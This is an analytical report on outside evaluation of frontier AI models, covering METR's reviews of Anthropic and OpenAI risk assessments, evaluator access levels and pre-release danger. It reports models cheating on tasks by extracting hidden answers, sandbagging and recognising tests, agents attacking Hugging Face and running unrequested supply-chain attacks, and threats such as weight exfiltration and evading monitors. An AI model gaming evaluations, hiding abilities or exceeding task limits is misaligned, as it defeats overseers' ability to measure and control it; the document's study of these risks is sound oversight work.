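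METR thought that its tasks could still distinguish a much more capable model from the best public ones. But it no longer considered them reliable enough for extrapolation, which a developer needs to estimate how many months remain before a threshold.

In June 2026 a different problem affected METR's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it submitted intermediate answers containing code that exposed the hidden tests. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways:

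| How METR counted cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

11,400 hours is nearly six years of work for one person at 2,000 hours a year. The interval is so wide because discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. Counting the attempts as failures may hide the model's ability to solve the same tasks honestly, and counting them as successes may credit it with skills it lacks. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

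METR still had to reach a conclusion, so it used other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research, and did not meet OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. That judgement was reasonable, but a warning would matter most when a model departs from the trend, and an argument based on the trend is weakest in that case.

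METR has since added harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gave the results in November and warned that abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure. Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones, and others are more open-ended. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than humans did.

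Longer tasks extend the scale, but timing people on them is expensive. If three experts each spend 200 hours on one task at $100 an hour (invented figures), timing them costs $60,000. METR has had to estimate how long people would need for some tasks, which adds another source of error.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam says he thinks the time horizon already exaggerates what models can do. He compares it with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI, and finds that models handle much shorter tasks in messy everyday work. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. His objection is a good reason not to assume that a model with a 16-hour horizon can replace a person for two working days. The objection is weaker in cyber, where an attacker can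 keep trying and a computer can often check whether an attack worked. Naam also used little data from Anthropic, the company with the clearest signs of acceleration.

### From test scores to staff surveys

Once tests saturate, developers have to rely more on what their staff tell them. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic based its case on automated research mainly on a survey of 16 employees. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR judged that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion. By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated too. The company still rated the risk as low, but with less confidence, according to the security blog.

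Staff can notice changes that a test misses, such as a model taking over a job nobody thought to measure, but they may be poor at estimating the overall effect. In informal polls at Anthropic in October, employees estimated that the company's strongest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, because staff had put little effort into their answers and speeding up employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. If half of a project's time goes to staff work and half to waiting for training runs, making the staff 12 times as fast would make the whole project only about 1.8 times as fast.

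METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compared how quickly Anthropic's models improved on a combined index of tests before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it considered this figure very uncertain. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

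The index may exaggerate the improvement in research as a whole because it covers tasks whose results are easy to check. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look faster. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 had given a figure of 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

These results suggest that Anthropic's formal warning was late. Its August report said that its models had not met its automated research threshold. METR later agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it "plausible" that they had already crossed the threshold. In early November, Anthropic said in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) said that Anthropic appeared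 to have crossed it already. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was giving her own opinion and had not seen the unredacted report. Anthropic declared the threshold met later that month, possibly four months after its models crossed it.

METR regards this threshold as an early warning, so crossing it doesn't mean a catastrophe is close. The delay still matters because, as Rodriguez explains, Anthropic plans to be monitoring all of its internal AI development and to have made its models harder to steal by the time it reaches the threshold. METR's wide range is consistent with Anthropic's view in August that it was still below the threshold.

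Forecasters outside the company did no better. METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Anthropic had at least looked for the problem before it was obvious. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, who said the company began the process with METR earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating.

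### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test might hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging, but evaluators usually assume that a model is trying to do well. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a set of tasks and the alert threshold is 50%. If it recognises 30% of the tasks as tests and deliberately fails them, it will score 42% and trigger no alert.

Evaluators can look for sandbagging in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the evaluation and showed substantial awareness of its situation. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports Apollo Research's finding that the model mentioned far less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being tested. The model may have been worse at recognising tests, or it may have recognised them without writing this down. In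 the second case, evaluators had lost a source of warning.

Forkast reports that in one of Apollo's tests for sandbagging, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to work out what the evaluators wanted but was completely wrong in about 70% of the samples. A model that misunderstands the purpose of a test will have trouble manipulating the result, but this is only temporarily reassuring, because a more capable model may guess correctly.

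METR found the model's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because if OpenAI could detect cheating and attempts to conceal it, the company would probably also detect more dangerous tendencies. This argument depends on the misbehaviour staying easy to see. METR said it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Evaluators could then find it hard to tell whether a model had improved or had become better at hiding its misbehaviour. METR thinks outsiders can't determine this with an ordinary test before release, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

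Evaluators can respond by making tests look more like ordinary work, comparing a model's behaviour in tests with records of its actual use, or training the model further on the tested task to see whether its score jumps. A large jump would suggest that the original score was too low, though it wouldn't show whether the model had been hiding an ability or had needed more training.

### Danger before release

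Even an accurate test can come too late if it is run a few weeks before public release, because a model could cause harm before then. METR made this argument on 17 January 2025 in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. Developers have good reasons to use a new model internally as soon as it works, especially for AI research. It could then sabotage research, copy its weights to computers outside the company's control, or persuade or coerce people into helping it. Some of these risks could arise even during training.

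METR compared frontier AI with research on dangerous pathogens and with nuclear technology, where society requires strong security long before anyone deploys a product. It also objected to companies developing powerful models in secret, because the public can't respond to a risk it doesn't know about.

Events in 2026 have strengthened the argument. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their cyber abilities. The speed-up at Anthropic also involved unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR examined three of them, whose training had finished between July and October. Evaluators who waited for their release would have missed some of the best evidence for the speed-up.

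Pre-release tests are still useful for misuse that depends on wide access. Release is also a public event, so outsiders can ask whether the developer tested the model first. Outsiders usually can't see when a company starts using a model internally, so a rule tied to that moment would rely on the company to report it.

One alternative is to assess everything a company uses over a fixed period. METR tried this in its pilot Frontier Risk Report, which examined the risk that agents inside four developers would escape human control between 16 February and 16 March 2026. This kind of assessment doesn't depend on a launch date, but if it happens only once or twice a year, it can miss a model that a company builds and uses between assessments.

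### The record that would settle the dispute

People who think the warnings come too early can cite the laboratory trial and Naam's data on everyday work, while those who think they come too late can cite Astra and Anthropic's research threshold. Both could be right, since a company may be cautious about one danger and slow to notice another. A few well-known cases aren't enough to establish how often each mistake occurs.

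A better record would begin before each major training run, with the developer writing down the probability that the planned model would cross each capability threshold, the test score that would trigger an alert, and the date by which it expected its safeguards to be ready. Later it would add the dates on which the alert came and the safeguards began working. People who hadn't made the forecast would then estimate when the model had actually crossed each threshold. If developers gave 50 models a 20% chance of crossing a threshold, about ten should have crossed it. Readers could also count the crossings that came without an alert and compare the length of each warning with the time the developer needed to get its safeguards working.

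The actual crossing date would be the hardest to establish. In cyber, once evaluators had built realistic networks, they could test older models on them. In biology, a laboratory trial that finishes too late to guide a release could still show whether the company had been right to raise an alarm. The absence of attacks would be weaker evidence, because the safeguards might have prevented them. But if a model with freely downloadable parameters matched a protected one on the tests, and attackers gained little from a year of access to it, the developer's threshold was probably too low.

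Researchers would also need more cases than any one company can provide. If four out of four crossings came with enough warning, the true rate of late warnings could still be as high as 53% at the usual 95% confidence level. With 20 out of 20, the upper limit would fall to 14%. Developers would have to combine their records to collect that many cases in a reasonable time, and they would first need to agree on what counts as crossing a threshold.

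## What outside evaluators have found

METR has reviewed five assessments Anthropic made of its own models. Each time, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was low. But it often doubted Anthropic's tests or arguments, and in one case it thought the models had plausibly crossed a threshold that Anthropic said they hadn't crossed.

| Anthropic's assessment | METR's review | What METR worked from | METR's view |
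|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (October 2025) | Published the same day | Unredacted drafts, internal evidence, answers from staff | Risk low |
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 March 2026 | Unredacted report and other material | Risk very low but not negligible; alignment tests may miss problems |
| Automated research (February 2026) | 8 May 2026 | Report and some unpublished material | Risk very low, but Anthropic's evidence inadequate |
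| Misalignment (August 2026) | 20 October 2026 | Internal version of the report only | Risk low, with doubts about the method |
| Automated research (August 2026) | 5 November 2026 | Private version of the report and extensive internal data | Risk low, but threshold plausibly crossed |

### The 2025 pilot

The first review covered *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), a practice run for reports that Anthropic expected it might later have to write. In the report, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues assessed whether the company's models might contribute to a later catastrophe by taking harmful actions that nobody intended. They judged the risk very low but not fully negligible.

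METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers nine ways a model could carry out sabotage. For example, it might corrupt the data used to train its successors, or copy itself to computers outside Anthropic. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of the assumptions the company's argument depended on, then asked staff follow-up questions. It also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the material behind it.

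METR graded its objections by whether they could change the main conclusion, and found none that would. An earlier draft of its review listed 23 issues, six of them significant, while the final version listed 12, three of them significant. Some of the 12 were new, so METR had dropped more than 11 of the original issues. METR wrote that the published report addressed many of them, but it may have dropped others because it changed its mind.

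The main remaining disagreement was over hidden reasoning. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning during a complex task, so people reading what it wrote would notice a harmful plan. METR mostly accepted this for complex plans, but thought a model might follow a simple harmful tendency, or recognise a test, without writing anything down. It considered this unlikely to have happened on a significant scale, partly because of experience with earlier models.

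Anthropic and METR also disagreed about whether a model would benefit from pretending to be weak. Anthropic reasoned that it would gain little, because staff would use it less and give it fewer chances to cause harm. METR replied that a model could mislead researchers about the longer trend and wait for a better opportunity. The disagreement didn't change the verdict on Opus 4, which METR thought too limited to pose much danger, but METR's argument would matter more for a stronger model.

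METR also checked what Anthropic had removed from the public version. It found the redactions small, justified and marked where they occurred, which readers could not have checked themselves. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective compute behind Opus 4.

Anthropic published an internal review by two of its researchers, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, alongside METR's review. METR had received a draft of the internal review while preparing its own, so it is hard to say which problems METR would have found without it. This limits what the two reviews can show about how insiders and outsiders compare.

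### Alignment tests that might miss misbehaviour

In its review of the sabotage report for Opus 4.6, METR mainly disagreed with Anthropic about the sensitivity of the alignment tests, which look for a tendency to act against people's intentions. Sensitivity is the share of real problems that a test detects. Suppose a set of tests would catch 90% of some kind of misbehaviour if the model acted normally, but the model recognises half the tests and behaves well in those. The sensitivity falls to 45%, so a clean result is much less reassuring.

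METR had some evidence for this concern. It knew of minor misbehaviour by Opus 4.6 that Anthropic's alignment tests had not caught, and suspected there might be more. It recommended that Anthropic investigate more deeply whether the model recognised tests and whether it disguised harmful reasoning.

METR still agreed with the main conclusion, but said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. No evaluator could have had that evidence before release. METR reviewed two versions of the report, dated 11 February and 3 March, and recommended that people read its review of the February version, the one Anthropic originally submitted. For the second review, METR (2026) also used its own measurements of the model and preliminary results from several unpublished evaluations.

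By August, Anthropic had acknowledged the problem but hadn't resolved it. Its *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes as one of four limitations of its misalignment assessment. Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk from "very low" to "low", according to a security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. The change alone doesn't show that METR's criticism caused it, since Anthropic was also assessing more capable models.

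METR then reviewed this part of the August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as "relatively lightweight". The reviewers used only Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they had no new test records that could settle a dispute about the tests. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but redacted nothing. According to a heading in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low.

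### Evidence on automated research

In May 2026 METR criticized Anthropic's February report more strongly. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR wrote that it would probably disagree if it had to rely only on the evidence in the report.

Much of the problem was the survey of 16 employees. METR objected to its small sample, how Anthropic framed the questions, and the lack of finer answer choices. Earlier METR research had also found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Even if all 16 had said that a model couldn't do a certain job, they could have been wrong, and up to about 17% of similar staff might have disagreed, at the 95% confidence level.

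METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. With 15 answers instead of 16, the limit in this example would rise only from about 17% to 18%, so the mistake made little statistical difference. But people who saw only the summary probably could not have noticed it.

METR also objected that Anthropic's argument concentrated on models taking over research completely, when AI could speed up research a great deal before then. A company might check whether a model could replace its scientists, correctly conclude that it couldn't, and miss that scientists using the model were working much faster.

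METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own evaluations of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field of research. But it found the conclusion of Anthropic's report inadequately supported, even with the changes Anthropic planned to make.

The August report addressed some of these criticisms. Anthropic considered whether AI had doubled its rate of progress, and it let METR see much more of the evidence. It was slower to improve its surveys, and METR still found the informal staff polls in October very weak evidence. According to The Indian Express, employees reported about twice the productivity gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, which might reflect a real change even if neither figure was accurate.

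Based on the wider evidence, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's 15 July models was low, but disputed whether they were below the early warning threshold. The review came out almost four months after that date, too late to affect the decision to use those models, though it could still affect how people understood them and what the company did next.

METR's work also influenced how people outside Anthropic saw the company's progress, but much of the measurement came from Anthropic. METR's figure of 1.9 came from Anthropic's index and was close to the 1.7 that the company had already published. METR added an outside judgement on how to explain the change, based on training data, internal documents and, according to Mowshowitz, about 15 interviews.

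Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports some disagreement and uncertainty within METR's team about that judgement. METR's view of what might slow future progress had also changed several times as it received more detailed information. ETV Bharat reported that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted many of the conclusions and promised a company analysis. Anthropic's own estimates had been rising, so it might have declared the threshold met without METR, though perhaps later than November.

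### A narrower test at the same company

METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 while also studying Anthropic's internal data. For the tests, METR had ten business days of access through an API, a channel for sending requests to a model. It gave the model five tasks, including a restricted-budget version of a competition to train a small language model quickly and a test of how well the model could assess conceptual arguments.

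METR asked whether using Opus 5.5 would now dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. It said it was not trying to verify whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and it did not assess the model's alignment.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that the company's internal measures did not show a sustained doubling in the pace of development that it could attribute to AI. It adds that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". Both statements may be accurate, but a reader could easily think METR had confirmed Anthropic's judgement about the threshold, which METR had not set out to check.

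Six weeks later, METR estimated that Anthropic's overall pace was about twice the old rate, which didn't necessarily contradict the system card. If the pace was 1.9 times the old rate and AI accounted for 80% of the extra 0.9, as METR estimated, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. That is just short of a doubling, but both estimates are uncertain enough that the true figure could be above or below two. A ten-day test of five tasks was unlikely to settle such a close question.

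### OpenAI's method for testing gpt-oss

METR had a clearer influence on gpt-oss in 2025 because it gave advice before OpenAI finished testing. OpenAI wanted to know whether someone could train its downloadable model to reach the High capability level in biology or cybersecurity. METR (2025) reviewed a draft of OpenAI's method, descriptions of the training data and records from a trial run on an earlier model, then met the researchers.

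OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, using data it could obtain. METR made 17 and marked six as urgent. OpenAI counted nine of the 17 as adopted, while METR's own table shows eight:

| Type of recommendation | Adopted, by METR's count |
|---|---|
| Better elicitation | 5 of 7 |
| Additional tests | 2 of 6 |
| Safeguards | 0 of 1 |
| Further information | 1 of 3 |

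OpenAI was much more willing to improve its existing tests than to add new ones. This is understandable given a deadline of 14 business days, but it limits how much an outsider can correct a plan that omits an important danger.

Several urgent recommendations concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory instructions. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had beaten experts on three of four biology tests, and ProtocolQA was the exception. A new model's result on that test could therefore strongly affect whether OpenAI classified the model as High. METR asked OpenAI to check the test more thoroughly and to train gpt-oss on similar problems, in case the model was more capable than its results showed.

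OpenAI did both. An earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated performance, so OpenAI fixed it and tested all the models again. This shows that an outside review can be useful without making a model look more dangerous. OpenAI also added laboratory protocols with deliberate errors to the training data, which removed a reason for the scores to be too low.

OpenAI did not give METR its criteria for calling a model High. It first described a "holistic process" that considered test results, threat scenarios and safeguards. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had internally registered thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share the thresholds, its reasons for them or the registration procedure. METR could therefore help OpenAI measure the model better but could not check how the company used the result to reach a decision.

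OpenAI also made METR remove a comparison between an early draft and the published paper, because OpenAI considered the draft confidential. The comparison concerned the same dispute about criteria. METR said the review process had not changed its conclusions, but the removal left readers with less evidence for judging OpenAI's response.

### Unrequested attacks in the British tests

The British AI Security Institute tested a version of GPT-6 Astra before release. In a complete simulation, the model sometimes attacked targets outside its assigned task, without being asked, through software those targets depended on. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, published by The Next Web in September 2026, gives the rate as 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

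OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity, so we can't infer from these rates how often the public version would do the same. But the two models differed greatly in this setting, and even the lower rate would matter for a company that ran many agents without such protection. At 6.3% per run, the chance of at least one unrequested attack in 20 independent runs is about 73%, and at 29.2% it is more than 99%.

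OpenAI already knew that Astra was very capable in cybersecurity and had placed it at the Critical level. The institute measured how often the model used this ability when nobody wanted it to, which the level does not capture. A model can become more dangerous in this respect without becoming more skilled, and a less skilled older model can still be dangerous if it often ignores the limits of its task.

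The institute published its findings on 28 September, after OpenAI had begun releasing Astra to selected customers. OpenAI may have received the findings earlier and acted on them, but outsiders can't tell from the publication date whether the tests changed the terms of the release.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face gave the first public warning when it disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before independent evaluators had begun to investigate. Four days later, OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible.

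Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. By their account, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. The researchers thought most of the agents' effort went into finding out how the evaluation was scored rather than stealing the answers.

The difference between those motives matters for prevention. A company that thought the agents were trying to get the answers might just hide the answers better. If the agents were trying to understand the scoring system, the company would also need to stop them from treating that system, and anything connected to it, as a target.

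The investigators could not have read all 70,000 messages and files themselves. Three people working eight hours a day for six days would together have to read about eight a minute. The investigators relied on AI agents whose reports were often wrong, so the overall numbers are probably more reliable than the account of why the agents they studied acted as they did, which required much more interpretation.

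METR's *Featured Research* lists the work as a "brief independent investigation". It relied on OpenAI's records, and OpenAI published its own technical report the same day, 26 August. OpenAI had announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, so the published investigation can't have caused that pause, though the investigators may have shared their findings with the company before then. The investigation gave the public an account from people outside OpenAI, and METR's president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony on the incident to the US Senate in September.

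Two smaller projects provide more direct evidence that outsiders can find problems that insiders miss. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its employees had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring and securing AI agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. In October, it reported that a METR employee and a Redwood employee had found a number of new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring system, also in three weeks. It is easier to confirm a vulnerability than to settle a disagreement about risk, because the company can reproduce the vulnerability and then check whether a fix works.

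### How much agreement is worth

METR agreed with five risk assessments, and Anthropic may well have been right each time that its models posed little catastrophic risk. An independent check has some value even when it finds nothing new, but how much reassurance it gives depends on how likely the reviewer would have been to disagree if the company had been wrong.

Suppose readers start 90% confident in a company's conclusion, and a reviewer accepts 95% of correct conclusions. The reviewer's agreement raises their confidence to only about 93% if the reviewer would also accept 60% of wrong conclusions, but to almost 99% if it would accept just 10% of them. Nobody has measured how often METR or any other evaluator accepts wrong conclusions. METR has been willing to call evidence inadequate, which suggests that it does not simply approve what it receives, but its reviews also relied heavily on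 information that the company had selected.

Outside evaluators also make mistakes. The British institute's hardest cyber range had a misconfigured router, and METR's team had not expected the acceleration it found at Anthropic. Anthropic's comments on the October misalignment review led METR to improve part of its method. Letting a developer comment can make a review more accurate, but it also gives the developer a chance to weaken criticism.

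Insiders sometimes report serious problems. Anthropic disclosed the eleven-month gap in its classifiers, and OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. Companies deserve credit for such discoveries in any fair comparison, but outsiders hear only about the ones that companies disclose.

Companies also influence the record by choosing what outsiders may examine. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on its evaluations of models. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with the developer, including all those on OpenAI and Anthropic models. The other three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, without company involvement. None of the 15 covers a Google model.

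This selection could make outside evaluation look either more or less valuable than it is. A company might open only the assessments it expects to pass, and outsiders would then confirm too many results. It might instead ask for help where its staff are least certain, which would lead outsiders to find more problems than usual. Anthropic has opened several risk assessments to METR, so it has received more published criticism of its assessments than companies that opened none. Judging companies by the number of criticisms would unfairly penalise Anthropic for this.

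Outside review is not automatic, even at Anthropic. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a formal role in its governance, could have requested an external review of the August report but had not done so when Mowshowitz discussed it in *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR reviewed two sections under other arrangements. Its agreement about misalignment and automated research is not a substitute for a review of the whole report, because the biology section would need different specialists.

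### Comparing outsiders with insiders

The existing cases don't show how much of the benefit came from the reviewers being outsiders. Any fresh reader might have spotted the missing survey answer or questioned a biology test. To find out, a developer could give the same evidence to an outside team and to a second internal team that had not worked on the original assessment. Neither team should see the other's conclusions, or the original team's, until it has submitted its own.

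The two teams would need the same time, tools and access. If outsiders got ten days through an API while insiders got a month with full records, the comparison would mostly measure the difference in access. The developer could vary access separately by giving some outside teams the full records and others only the report. It should also choose the assessments at random, or include every assessment over a fixed period, so it couldn't pick only the easy ones.

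The overlap between the teams would help to estimate how much both had missed. If the internal team finds *a* flaws, the outside team finds *b*, and they have *m* in common, a simple estimate of the total is:

*N* = *ab* / *m*

If insiders find 20 flaws and outsiders find 15, with ten in common, the estimated total is 30. Together the teams found 25 different flaws, so they probably missed about five. If they had only five in common, the estimated total would be 60, and they would have missed about half. The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. Obvious flaws tend to appear on both lists, which makes the estimate of hidden ones too low.

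Researchers could check this by planting known mistakes in a test version of an assessment, such as a miscounted answer, a weak elicitation method or a conclusion that doesn't follow from the data. They could then count how many each team missed. Planted mistakes may differ from the ones people make naturally, so researchers would also need to follow real assessments and see which criticisms later evidence supported.

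The developer should also write down its planned decision before it reads the outside review, and record any change afterwards. A review can find many flaws without affecting the release, or find a single flaw that stops it. Even with these records, a handful of reviews would provide little evidence about rare but important changes. If outside reviews change one decision in five, there is about an 11% chance that ten reviews change none.

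## How much outsiders need to see, and what they have been shown

METR's ten days of tests on Claude Opus 5.5 could not settle whether AI had doubled Anthropic's pace of research. Its 11 weeks inside the company came much closer, because it could study training data and unreleased models and interview staff, none of which is possible through an API. Access matters as much for tests of dangerous capabilities. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability. But if the evaluator used the same interface as the public, the same score could also mean that the model refused, a filter blocked a correct answer, or the evaluator ran out of time before finding a prompt that worked.

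### What a developer can give an evaluator

The European Union's Code of Practice asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means. In January 2026, Jacob Charnock, Alejandro Tlaie, Kyle O'Brien and two colleagues proposed a way to describe such access in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They treat access to the model, information about it and time separately, since a developer may provide plenty of one but little of another.

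With black-box access, an evaluator can send the model requests and read its answers. A developer might offer only the guarded version it plans to sell, or it might also provide a helpful-only version, switch off the filters and show the model's raw chain of thought. The chain of thought helps an evaluator tell whether a model couldn't solve a problem or decided not to.

Grey-box access adds a limited view inside the model and the chance to train it further on data of the evaluator's choosing. The evaluator may, for instance, see how likely the model was to write each token, which is a word or part of a word. Suppose a model gives a workable answer to a dangerous question once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who collects 100 answers has about a 90% chance of seeing no workable one, while an attacker who asks 1,000 times has about a 63% chance of getting at least one. If the developer reveals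 the model's probability for every possible next token, the evaluator can take a known correct answer and calculate how likely the model was to write it:

log *P*(answer) = Σ log *P*(token | question and earlier tokens)

One pass through the answer then replaces thousands of samples. The result covers only that exact wording, so it understates the model's chance of answering correctly. It can still reveal an ability that a small sample would miss.

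White-box access covers the whole model, so evaluators can read and alter its activations (the numbers it computes while processing a request) and use gradients, which show how a small change to each parameter would alter the result. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which interfering with a model's internal state uncovered dangerous abilities that ordinary questioning had missed. These methods are most useful when a model might be deliberately underperforming, because evaluators don't have to rely on what it writes.

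Information can be just as important. The taxonomy covers a model's training data, the settings and tools it will have in use, the company's own test results, and its safeguards. The least a company can offer about its test results is a yes-or-no assurance, such as the one OpenAI once gave METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. At the other extreme, the company hands over its full reports and transcripts, so the evaluator can check whether a low score came from a weak test. Training data can matter even when the evaluator's own test worked perfectly. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, John Steidley of Palisade Research said that outsiders need training data records to tell whether a developer trained a model to do well on a test of whether it resists being shut down. A good result could reflect practice on that kind of test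 rather than a model that accepts being turned off.

The Code of Practice treats 20 business days as enough for most model evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got one week. Charnock and colleagues think that with three weeks or less, evaluators usually have no time to design new tests, build the software a model needs to show its full ability, or repeat tests that went wrong. A longer period delays the release, and the developer may keep changing the model during it, so that the evaluators' results describe a version nobody will use.

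Deeper access also exposes more of a developer's confidential information. An evaluator who sees enough token probabilities may be able to work out the size of parts of the model, and one who works for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how between them. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with methods from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically, logs of every file an evaluator opens, and reading rooms on the company's premises. An API can also provide some white-box tools while the parameters stay on the developer's servers.

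They combine model access and information into three levels. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, which might suit a minor update. AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, for a model much more capable than the last. AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information, for a step change in ability or a release that depends on the evaluation. They match these levels, in order, to the Code's terms "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. By that reading, a developer could meet the Code's "best practice" without letting an evaluator see anything inside the model.

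### What a low score supports at each level

Suppose evaluators want to know whether a model could guide a novice through an attack on a hospital's network. The model solves 30 of 100 practice tasks, which is below the alert threshold of 50%. The table shows what evaluators could conclude from that score with different levels of access. The scores and timings are invented.

| Access | What the evaluators did | What a score of 30% supports |
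|---|---|---|
| Public interface, a few days | Sent ordinary requests; the model refused 40 tasks | An ordinary user would get limited help from the guarded model |
| AL1, one week | Used a helpful-only version and standard prompts | Refusals don't explain the score, but better elicitation might raise it |
| AL2, four weeks | Trained the model on similar tasks and checked the company's test methods | An attacker using known methods would probably stay below the threshold |
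| AL3, eight weeks | Also examined the model's internals, its training data and full transcripts of the company's tests | Deliberate failure and a faulty test are unlikely explanations as well |

Through the public interface, the model attempted 60 tasks and solved half of them. Its true score would be 50%, exactly at the threshold, if the 40 tasks it refused were equally hard, and 70% if it could have solved all of them. The evaluators can't tell which figure is closer to the true score, so they haven't shown that the model is below the threshold.

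How much a low score should reassure outsiders depends on how often the testing misses dangerous models. Nobody knows the real miss rates, but suppose there is a 20% chance that this model is dangerous, and that a safe model always scores below the alert. If testing at AL1 misses 60% of dangerous models, a low score reduces the chance of danger only to 13%. If testing at AL2 misses 30%, the chance falls to 7%, and if testing at AL3 misses 10%, it falls to about 2%.

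Outsiders need much less access to trust a high score. If the model had solved 60 tasks through the public interface, they would not need its gradients to conclude that it could solve them.

### Looking at the company as well as the model

The taxonomy describes tests of a model, so its three dimensions leave out some things an evaluator needs to judge a company, such as conversations with staff and the right to publish. Those became the main points of negotiation in 2026.

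Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for the Frontier Risk Report it published in May. According to METR, they also shared non-public information about the models' capabilities, the company's internal use and monitoring of AI, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public information METR could disclose in the public report, but METR says they "had no editorial control" over it. A company could therefore keep non-public evidence for a conclusion it disliked out of the public report, but it couldn't change the conclusion.

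OpenAI allowed closer access that summer, when a METR researcher and a Redwood researcher spent three weeks looking for flaws in its monitoring system. They could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, but OpenAI escorted them on site, and their company-issued devices never left the building. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the researchers couldn't independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI told them it had fixed every vulnerability that affected its safeguards in actual use, but they had not verified the fixes.

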